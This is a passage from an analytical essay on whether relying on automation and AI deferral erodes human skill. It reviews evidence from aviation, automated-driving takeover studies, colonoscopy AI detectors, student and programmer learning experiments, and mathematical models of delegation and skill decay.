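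Much of what the French investigators found suggests that the pilots lacked skill. Neither co-pilot had trained in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. The investigators thought that understanding the physics of high-altitude flight better could have helped the pilots see how quickly their situation would deteriorate and begin a descent in time.

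Other findings suggest that the crew lost awareness of what was happening. The failure took them completely by surprise. Messages appeared in quick succession on the cockpit display, but none identified the airspeed fault. The flight director's steering bars disappeared and came back several times, which may have made them look reliable when they were not. The investigators concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings, and never realised that the aircraft was stalling. The crew ignored the first stall warning, and other crews who had heard a brief one in cruise had tended to treat it as false.

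The two explanations are hard to separate because each loss makes the other worse. A pilot who had felt an aircraft shake before a stall at high altitude would have been more likely to recognise the shaking and understand what was happening. Understanding this early would in turn have reduced the skill needed, since the remedy was to stop climbing and descend. Keeping track of the situation is also partly a skill, and it was the one Casner's pilots were worst at when they navigated without the computer.

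The findings on flight 447 fit never-skilling, where people never learn a skill in the first place, at least as well as deskilling, though people often cite the flight as a case of pilots who had forgotten how to fly. Pilots hardly ever flew by hand at high altitude, and the investigators wrote that training did not fill this gap, so the co-pilots had never properly learned to do it.

Casner's 16 pilots faced a similar fault when the experimenters blocked their airspeed measurements. Almost all of them came close to a stall, but 15 eventually diagnosed the problem, and 14 lowered the nose at the first stall warning. They were in a simulator, however, where pilots expect something to go wrong. The comparison suggests that surprise mattered a great deal over the Atlantic, but it doesn't prove this, because the aircraft, altitude and pilots' experience also differed.

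Researchers could separate lost awareness from lost skill by pausing the simulation, giving the person a full and correct account of the situation, and letting them continue. If the person still fails, they lack the skill, whereas success would show that they had lost track of the situation. Reading a mammogram that an AI has deferred is already close to this test. If a radiologist's accuracy on such scans falls over the years and the scans have not become harder, lost awareness is an unlikely explanation.

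### How quickly drivers take over

Driving experiments separate lost awareness from lost skill better than accidents do, because drivers are unlikely to lose skill during an afternoon in a simulator. Most of these experiments concern Level 2 and Level 3 automation. In a Level 2 car, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. In a Level 3 car, the driver may read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over.

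Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 129 takeover experiments in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. They measured takeover time from the alarm, or the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The mean was 2.72 seconds. At 130 km/h, the highest speed that current international rules allow for a Level 3 lane-keeping system, a car travels almost 100 metres in that time.

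The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds, and having more time available added 1.35 seconds. Drivers who could see the request coming, for example from the weather or the traffic, were about half a second faster. Age made no clear difference.

The finding most relevant to fallbacks is that drivers were a full second faster at their second takeover than at their first. A single rehearsal, often in the same session, made about as much difference as putting down a phone. The drivers had probably learned what the alarm meant and that it might sound again. They can hardly have been recovering their driving skill, since they had used it on their way to the laboratory.

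The 2.72-second average takeover time is probably too favourable for rare emergencies, because many of the recorded takeovers were not the driver's first. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through more than one condition. A driver who has to take over once in two years has little more practice than someone doing it for the first time. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend working on preparing and training drivers to take over instead of developing new kinds of alarm, which may save little time.

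Takeover time is also a weak measure of takeover quality. Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time, because they use it to check their mirrors and settle into position, so a slow response can be a careful one. In some experiments, drivers under pressure responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too hard. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to respond fast from the motivation to do so, and takeover time reflects both. Average takeover times also leave out drivers who never responded.

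A later review, *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026), adds to these doubts with evidence from real roads. It reports that people respond faster on the road than in simulators, and cites a road experiment in which drivers' visual attention took at least 15 seconds to return to its normal pattern for manual driving. A driver can thus have both hands on the wheel within three seconds and still be catching up with the traffic long afterwards. Bainbridge's plant operators, who came in early to get a feel for the process, also needed time to catch up.

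The evidence is mixed on whether drivers perform worse at takeover after longer periods of automation. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, describes simulator studies in which drivers steered worse, reacted later and swerved harder after a period of automation, with stronger effects after longer periods. But in another study, in which 52 people took over after 5, 15, 45 or 60 minutes of automated driving, performance did not decline steadily with time, and the 15-minute group did best overall. When the participants repeated the drive, their performance changed markedly, which the researchers took as a sign of rapid adaptation. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that drivers improved between their first and second takeovers.

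### What changes with repeated use

Nearly all of these experiments tested people who were new to the system, which may have made them unusually careful. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a car that seemed to drive itself through traffic jams, while a hidden human drove it. The assessors knew they were allowed to look away, but they mostly kept watching the road.

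That care seems to wear off. In *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, a study for the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety research body, drivers new to Level 2 automation at first paid more attention to their surroundings with the system on than when driving by hand. After six to eight weeks, their attention with the system on had fallen significantly on the simpler of the highways. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people for four weeks. In two of the three groups, drivers using the system were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group's rate was high from the start.

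Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system as they drove with Tesla's Autopilot for a month. The car reminded them to pay attention, escalated its warnings if they did not respond, and finally slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot. Over the month, they responded to the reminders more quickly, so fewer warnings escalated. But they also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, and set off more first reminders. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car warned them, which response times alone would not have shown.

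L3Pilot, a European research project on Level 3 cars, studied repeated use on a larger scale. *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences*, by Metz, Wörle and colleagues, reports that drivers who used an automated system on several trips got used to it, trusted it more and rated it well. The project could not establish whether, or how, automation affects manual driving just after the car hands back control. A separate report by Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2021) describes a simulator experiment in which 61 drivers used a motorway system in six sessions. Some had a Level 3 system and others a Level 4 system, which can reach a safe state without the driver. Attention and opinions changed in much the same way for both groups, but how responses to takeover requests changed depended strongly on the level.

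Practice at taking over seems to help. In a five-day simulator experiment with 49 people, drivers were unsteady in their lane immediately after regaining control, but less so as the week went on. Two other experiments, at the Technical University of Munich, tested whether regular requests for help also prepare drivers for a failure that comes without one.

The Munich researchers had 45 people drive the same city commute five times over 9 to 13 days, with a Level 2 system doing the steering and braking. For 22 of them, the system handled everything. For the other 23, it reached its limits five times in every drive, and the driver had to take over with four seconds' notice. Near the end of the last drive, the system failed without warning in both groups. It ignored a low speed limit and kept going towards a construction barrier, while the display still showed it as active. At the legal speed,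 a driver had almost six seconds to act after reaching the speed sign.

In the group with the flawless system, 19 of 22 drivers acted only after passing the sign, 8 of those came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and 2 of the 22 hit the barrier. In the group that had been taking over all along, 15 of 23 acted only after the sign, 4 of those came within 1.5 seconds, and one hit the barrier. The second group also reacted significantly faster. This happened even though the car tracked drivers' eyes and warned them whenever they looked away for too long. The two groups spent nearly the same total time looking away.

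The researchers ran the two experiments half a year apart with separately recruited participants, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. The result still supports Bainbridge's remark that operators stay in practice when alarms go off all day. It is also a reason to be careful about raising an AI's coverage, because a system that defers to people less often leaves them less ready for a case where it should have deferred but didn't.

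Some studies of experienced users find no problem. Safe Home Alabama, a state road-safety site, summarises research on Level 1 systems, which control either speed or steering but not both. Drivers who had got used to these systems responded to emergencies no worse than before. They still have to do the other task continuously, which probably keeps them engaged in driving.

None of these driving studies shows whether people lose the ability to drive. They measure what researchers call *behavioural adaptation*, which covers changes in trust, attention and habits, and most of the experiments last between a few minutes and a few weeks. *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur* divides these changes into a learning phase of three to four weeks, a trust phase of one to six months, and later adjustments that continue for up to two years. The month-long Autopilot study covers roughly the learning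 phase. Tatel and Ackerman estimate that people lose half their gain in accuracy after six and a half months without practice, which is much longer than even the six-to-eight-week study.

Drivers of today's cars also still get practice. Participants in the AAA Foundation study used automation more than 70% of the time but still did a good deal of manual driving. If Mengelkoch's results carry over from aircraft to cars, that may be enough to preserve steering and braking skills for years. Anticipating what other road users will do is more like the pilots' navigation and could fade sooner. Researchers would have to test the same drivers' manual driving over several years to find out.

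## Whether using AI lowers unaided performance

The pilots and drivers in the previous studies left control to a machine. Doctors, students and programmers who use AI mostly keep doing the task themselves while the AI advises them, and they might lose more skill than pilots or less. Several research teams have measured how people perform without AI after a period of working with it. Two of these studies tested doctors who perform colonoscopies, and their results at first seem to conflict.

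### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. An AI polyp detector marks anything in the live video that looks like a polyp. The doctor still steers the camera, searches the bowel and decides what to remove.

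*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI detection tool at the end of 2021. The clinics were taking part in a trial that automatically switched the AI on some days and off on others, so some colonoscopies were still done without it. The study compared these with colonoscopies from before the AI arrived, using about three months on each side and leaving out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after its arrival. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

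Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by nearly a third (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Detection fell at all four clinics.

This comparison had no control group of clinics that went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed around the end of 2021 could have caused the fall. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for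 age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The fall also varied widely between doctors and clinics. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, a change that chance could easily explain. If the five women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 26.4%, so they account for roughly four of the six percentage points lost. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, also lost the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

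The most puzzling result is that on days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. AI has often raised detection in randomised trials, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites one in which it rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. If the detector was helping in Poland too, something else must have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. The doctors might have become less careful in general, but a change in the patients would have had the same effect.

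Many trials compare colonoscopies with and without AI by doctors who do both. Budzyń and colleagues argue that if using AI makes these doctors worse without it, the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI. In Poland, a comparison within the second period alone would show AI raising detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but would leave out the earlier rate of 28.4%.

The journal later printed several letters about the study. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that the doctors were reallocating their skill. A doctor who can count on the AI to spot polyps may spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is off or wrong. Levartovsky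 and Kopylov worried instead that the measure leaves out sessile serrated lesions, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas. In a reply printed with the letters, the Polish team agreed that the loss could be greater if the measure included these lesions. They also described their study as hypothesis-generating, not conclusive. Sánchez also considers it hypothesis-generating, a "signal" from a design open to confounding.

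Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice seems an unlikely reason. The doctors did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first, and another 734 with it. Even pilots and other trainees who stop using a skill altogether tend to take many months to lose it, and these doctors never stopped. More likely, they had changed how they searched. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when an AI detector was running, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support.

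So the Polish study is weaker evidence for premise 3, that less practice lowers skill, than the headline figures suggest. It may show that people can perform worse without AI even though they have kept up most of their practice. An organisation would respond to this differently than to lost skill, since a doctor who has stopped searching carefully may need only a reminder, while one who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like needs training.

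### No lasting loss in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

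The Norwegian researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's national registry uses this measure in place of the adenoma detection rate because it doesn't require a laboratory to examine the polyp.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 2,120 | 1,154 |
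| What counts as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection with AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later detection without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, later without AI against before | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

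Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors' overall rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because of a change in how many procedures each doctor did. Three of the seven, all of whom had started with below-average rates, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The odds ratio is close to 1 after adjusting for which doctor did each procedure. Of the 13 doctors in both groups, six did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two stayed about the same.

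### Whether the two studies conflict

One significant result and one non-significant result can easily come from the same effect. For experienced doctors, the two studies' confidence intervals for the odds ratio overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. For a doctor who starts at 28%, an odds ratio in that range would mean a fall to between 23% and 26%, which is compatible with both studies. The difference between the two results could also be due to chance, since the logarithms of the odds ratios differ by about 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.17, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.07.

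The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors no longer have the AI. That would fit a change in how doctors search better than a loss of skill, because people can drop a lazy habit faster than they can relearn what they have forgotten. The Polish timing is more relevant to deferral, because a radiologist receives the scans an AI is uncertain about while the AI is in use, not after a few months without it.

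The choice of outcome could explain part of the difference as well. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed almost the same, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after. If the fall was real, then, it probably consisted mostly of less dangerous growths, and many of these are small. The Norwegian measure ignores polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would miss a decline limited to the smallest ones. (Advanced adenomas are too rare in a study of this size to rule out a moderate decline in those too.)

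Finally, the experienced Norwegian doctors may not have relied on the AI much. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. A person who ignores an AI's advice has little reason to get worse when the AI is removed. The less experienced doctors did find more polyps with the AI, and after it was removed they did neither clearly better nor clearly worse than before they had it. But their last-phase procedures came an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones, and the experience they gained in that time could have hidden a loss.

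The same difficulty affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after they began using an AI detector. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called the result a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors can improve for many reasons over three years.

Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that experienced doctors who use a detector for a few months are unlikely to have a large and lasting loss in unaided performance. The studies do not rule out a smaller loss while the doctors are still using the AI.

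### What learners lose and gain

People who are still learning may never acquire the skill (never-skilling), and their work with AI can hide this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares students' scores on assignments, where they could use AI, with their scores on supervised exams, where they could not. The assignment scores were much higher, but assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap cannot be attributed to AI. In a better test, some learners practise with AI and others without it, and then all of them take the same exam without AI.

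*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, it took place in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the semester's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

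GPT Base raised students' grades on the practice problems by 48%. But on the exam without AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, which is like scoring about 50 instead of 60. Students with GPT Tutor also did better in practice, and they largely avoided the loss on the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base, the unrestricted version, as a "crutch".

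This is strong evidence because the researchers decided who got which tool, and all groups had the same sessions on the same topics. The groups differed in how much of the thinking students had to do, and that was enough to change what they learned.

Programmers learning something new on the job show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Of these, 29 had been writing code for at least seven years. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

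The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to the summary *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). It was 17 percentage points, often misreported as "17%", which is about a quarter of the score of the group without AI. The AI users did not finish significantly faster either, partly because some spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant.

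The quiz covered finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out writing code, partly because they wanted to test the skills a person needs to supervise an AI that writes code. They think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of everyone's screen and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used it. People who handed the whole task to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, and those who began on their own but came to rely on it averaged 35%. Those who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their errors averaged 24% and were also the slowest. Averages were higher for people who asked only about concepts (65%), asked for explanations along with the code (68%), or had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood (86%).

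These differences are suggestive, but each pattern included an average of only four or five of the 26 AI users, and they chose how to use the assistant. Someone curious enough to ask why the code works might have done well on the quiz anyway. The Turkish experiment is better evidence that how people use AI matters, because the researchers assigned the hints.

Both experiments measured learning over hours, so they cannot show whether people who learn less at first catch up later, which determines whether never-skilling is a serious problem. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025, using the records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Yao could not see who used AI, so he or she inferred it from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections after a failure.

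Among people who had not reached the finals of two major contests that ban AI, those with stronger signs of AI use improved less. Each additional standard deviation of these signs was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of 300 points. Among finalists, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero. In one of the contests, finalists who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared did slightly better if their practice had shifted further towards AI-like patterns. Their teams solved about 0.16 more problems, against an average of 4.8.

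Yao's explanation is that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that qualifying rounds without AI keep out the first group. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The result for recent finalists rests on 67 people and a score that each of them shared with two teammates. The signs of AI use are also doubtful, because the change in practice did not clearly begin when AI tools came out and was largest on hard problems that AI handled badly. The 18 points are only 6% of the average gain, so even if Yao is right, learning slowed only modestly.

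The clearest case in the other direction comes from trainee doctors in Kraków. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with an AI detector and three who had learned without one. Each had done at least 500 supervised procedures in training. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor did afterwards without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others, and also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%).

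The difference in adenoma detection is less certain than its confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points suggests, because the study had 6,000 patients but only six trainees, and trainees vary a lot. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If rates differ between trainees with a standard deviation of six points, two randomly chosen groups of three will be at least five points apart about three times in ten. The study was also retrospective and took place at a single centre, and the trainees had different mentors.

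Still, Orzeszko and colleagues offer a plausible reason why trainees might learn from this kind of AI. The detector raises many false alarms, and checking each one may get trainees into the habit of looking closely. It also points out polyps they would have missed. Trainees still do the search themselves and get feedback on it, which is closer to GPT Tutor's hints than to GPT Base's answers.

Yao describes two workplace studies that also found that people learned from AI. Call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before getting it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than a control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them scored either well or badly. This may be because AI helps some beginners learn but does the work for others.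 People may also need some expertise before they can learn much from an AI's answers.

### From advice to deferral

In nearly all of these studies, the AI advised people on work they were still doing, so the results could overstate or understate the effect of deferral on skill.

These studies could overstate the loss of skill under deferral, because a deferred case demands full effort. A radiologist reading one has no marked area to wait for and no answer to copy, so she must work unaided, like the programmers without AI who had to find and fix their own errors. If the Polish doctors did worse because they had got used to prompts, a system that only defers would give her no prompts to get used to. Systems that defer some cases and advise on the others, like the one in the Spanish mammography trial, could still have this problem.

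The experiments could understate the effect because none of them took away much practice. The Polish doctors still did most of their usual number of unaided colonoscopies, whereas deferral in the wildlife system described earlier would remove nearly all of a reviewer's practice. A person also might not learn anything from the cases the AI kept. The Kraków trainees saw every polyp that the detector marked, but a radiologist never sees the scans that an AI has cleared by itself.

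Even a loss the size of the Polish one could matter for deferral, if it occurred on deferred cases. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, so the doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients. Suppose a doctor used to find adenomas in 80% of the patients who had any. After a loss of a fifth, the doctor would find them in only 64%. If the AI would have found them in 70% of the same cases, the doctor has gone from better than the AI to worse. We can't tell from the Polish figures whether this happened, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctors missed, and the figures cover ordinary patients rather than those an AI found difficult.

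Deferral may be riskier than advice for learners, because trainees usually start with easy cases and a deferral system handles most of those itself. Yao mentions research by Beane on a similar change in surgery. Surgical robots let the expert at the console control the procedure with less help from a trainee. The approved ways of learning to operate stopped working, and some trainees found their own ways to practise. Yao also cites a study of an accounting firm where reliance on automated software eroded the accountants' expertise in tasks they were still responsible for. In both cases, the technology took over work that people had learned from, as deferral does. Neither involved an AI that chose which cases to hand back, so they provide little evidence about how much a trainee could learn from a steady supply of hard cases.

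## How reliance and skill affect each other over time

Premise 2 of the case against deferral is that deferral gives the person less practice. How much less depends on how many cases they still see and how useful the easy cases, which mostly go to the AI, were as practice.

### What kind of practice deferral removes

The number of cases each person sees depends on staffing as well as coverage. Suppose ten radiologists each read 5,000 mammograms a year, and a system like the Dutch one handles 38% of them. If all ten stay, each reads 3,100. If the hospital keeps only six, each reads almost 5,200, slightly more than before. In that case, premise 2 is false if practice means only the number of scans read, although the AI was unsure about every one of those scans. The wildlife system cuts the monthly images from 109,000 to about 1,000, so a team of a hundred reviewers would have to shrink to one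 to keep the workload per person the same.

Difficult cases are arguably the best practice available. People learn from mistakes and near-mistakes, and an experienced radiologist makes few of either on clearly healthy scans. She may learn more from a hundred doubtful scans than from several thousand clear ones. She also gets practice on the kind of scan the system will leave to her.

Two earlier results fit this argument. The Munich drivers who took over regularly reacted faster to an unannounced failure, and the Kraków trainees who checked many false alarms later found more adenomas. But the Munich researchers compared regular takeovers with none, and the Kraków trainees got their doubtful cases on top of complete colonoscopies. The results suggest that difficult cases help, but they don't show that difficult cases can replace routine ones.

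The argument for having people review routine cases is that they recognise the abnormal by comparing it with the normal. A radiologist learns how much healthy breasts vary by reading thousands of healthy scans. If she sees only doubtful ones, she may start to treat a suspicious shadow as ordinary, or to call women back for more tests over scans she would once have considered normal. Clear cancers are useful too, because they plainly show signs that are faint in harder cases.

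Feedback may matter as much as difficulty. A person learns from a mistake only after finding out about it, and a cancer missed in screening may go undetected for a year or more. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) makes the related point that a system's design determines which problems get independent human effort and corrective feedback. A radiologist could work hard for years on the scans an AI defers to her and learn little if nobody tells her whether she read them correctly.

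Studies of people who choose when to use AI don't settle the question, because these people often keep the easy cases and hand over the hard ones. In the last of three survey waves in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), AI consultation for difficult problems reached 74%. Participants stayed confident that they could solve simple problems alone, but their confidence doesn't show that they could. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of radiologists the same number of scans for a year, with one group getting only uncertain scans and the other the usual mix. They would then test both groups on both kinds.

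### Skill when the AI's share of the work is fixed

The amount of practice can also change over time, because people who lose skill have more reason to rely on the AI, which reduces their practice further. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe this loop with two equations:

rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − D·p·s]

rate of change of p = k·p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

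Here s is the person's skill, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. The person gives a share p of tasks to the AI, whose skill on the same scale is a. D is the strength of decay relative to learning, and k sets how quickly the person adjusts p relative to how quickly skill changes.

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning. The person practises on the tasks they keep, and learns more from each one when their skill is lower. D·p·s represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks handed over and with the person's current skill. The factor s(1 − s) slows all change as skill nears 0 or 1, which keeps skill within that range. Huang and Vishnoi describe this factor as a modelling choice rather than a claim about how people learn.

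In the second equation, (1 − s)² is the penalty for the person's imperfect work and (1 − a)² is the penalty for the AI's. When the person's penalty is larger, p rises and the person delegates more. When the AI's is larger, p falls.

Suppose first that p never changes, so only the first equation matters. Skill stops changing when learning and forgetting are equal, which happens when

s = (1 − p) / (1 − p + D·p)

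If the person delegates half the tasks and D is 2, this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third. The person's skill ends up at one third whether it starts above or below that level. The starting point affects only how long this takes.

A deferral system with constant coverage resembles this case, with p as the coverage. The table applies the formula to three systems from earlier sections, for three values of D.

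| Share of cases the AI decides | Final skill if D = 0.1 | Final skill if D = 0.5 | Final skill if D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% (Dutch screening system) | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 80% (the 1,000-case example) | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 99% (wildlife images) | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

How much skill people lose depends heavily on D. With weak decay, Dutch radiologists would keep nearly all their skill, but with D at 2 they would lose more than half. Huang and Vishnoi use 2 in their illustrations but did not measure D in any group of people. They also assume that unpractised skill drifts towards zero. If it drifted towards half of full skill instead, a person who delegated half their tasks with D at 2 would end up with two thirds of full skill rather than one third.

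### When people delegate more as the AI outperforms them

If p can change, the model has two stable end states. In one, the person is fully skilled and delegates nothing. In the other, the person has no skill and delegates everything. Which one the person reaches depends on which side of a boundary they start on.

Suppose the AI and two people all have a skill of 0.5, and D is 2. Neither person has an immediate reason to delegate more or less, because the AI is as good as they are. The first person delegates 30% of tasks. Learning is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and forgetting is 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30, so their skill rises slightly. They become better than the AI, delegate less, practise more and end up fully skilled.

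The second person delegates 40%. Learning is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and forgetting is 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40, so skill falls. At this level of skill, delegating more than one third causes a decline. The AI is now better than the person, who therefore delegates more, practises less and ends up dependent. Two people with the same ability and the same AI can end up at opposite extremes because of a ten-point difference in how much they delegated at first.

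Beginners are more at risk because they become dependent at a lower share of delegation. Even high skill does not fully protect people, since at every skill level below 1, some share of delegation leads to dependence.

With a better AI, more starting points lead to dependence. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the person who delegates 30% of tasks now ends up dependent. Their skill still rises at first, but the AI outperforms them, so they also delegate more. They would start delegating less only if their skill passed 0.8, and the growing delegation takes away the practice they would need to get there. Even someone who starts with a skill of 0.8 becomes dependent if they delegate more than 11% of tasks, whereas the person who matched the weaker AI could delegate up to 33%.

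Dependence on AI can look like a success for a long time. Someone with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 30% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5 has a lower average penalty (0.327) than they would working alone (0.36). But Huang and Vishnoi prove that a person who starts out less skilled than the AI will eventually do worse with it than they would have without it. The better the AI, the longer it can take before the loss shows.

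This proof makes the strong assumption that anyone who practises without AI eventually reaches perfect skill, and so becomes better than any imperfect AI. If a radiologist could never become better than the AI at reading some kind of scan, even with unlimited practice, giving up that practice would not necessarily make the results worse in the long run.

### Whether dependence really becomes self-sustaining

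Huang and Vishnoi tried several variations, such as other penalty formulas and people who misjudge the AI, and found two end states in each. In one variation, people learn something from the AI's answers, which raises the dependent person's skill above zero but does not remove the dependent state. However, all the variations keep the same basic loop, and models with other forces can behave differently.

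*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) simulates a population whose members copy whoever seems to be doing better. Working alone maintains skill, and using AI erodes it. But AI-assisted work also becomes less valuable as more people use AI, because their results look alike. The population has two stable states only if the effect of skill loss outweighs this loss of value by a large enough margin. Otherwise it settles into a single state, which can be a mixture of people who use AI and people who don't.

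Individual differences weaken the loop further. When Frigerio and colleagues simplify their model by giving everyone the average skill, they find two stable states if the benefit of AI is between 0.33 and 0.92, on a scale where a fully skilled person's unaided work is worth 1. When they account for each person's own skill, the range narrows to between 0.79 and 0.96. People who still work alone stay good at it, so working alone remains attractive even when average skill has fallen. Populations with the same average skill, about 0.6 in one set of simulations, also ranged from groups in which nearly everyone was close to that average to groups divided between experts and people with almost no skill. A hospital that needs a fallback for every shift would fare very differently in these two cases.

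In the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), more AI assistance always lowers people's long-run skill, but it lowers productivity only if two conditions both hold: the harm from lost skill outweighs the AI's contribution, and unused skill decays fast enough. If decay is close to zero, productivity cannot fall. The model therefore allows for people to become less skilled while people and AI together become more productive.

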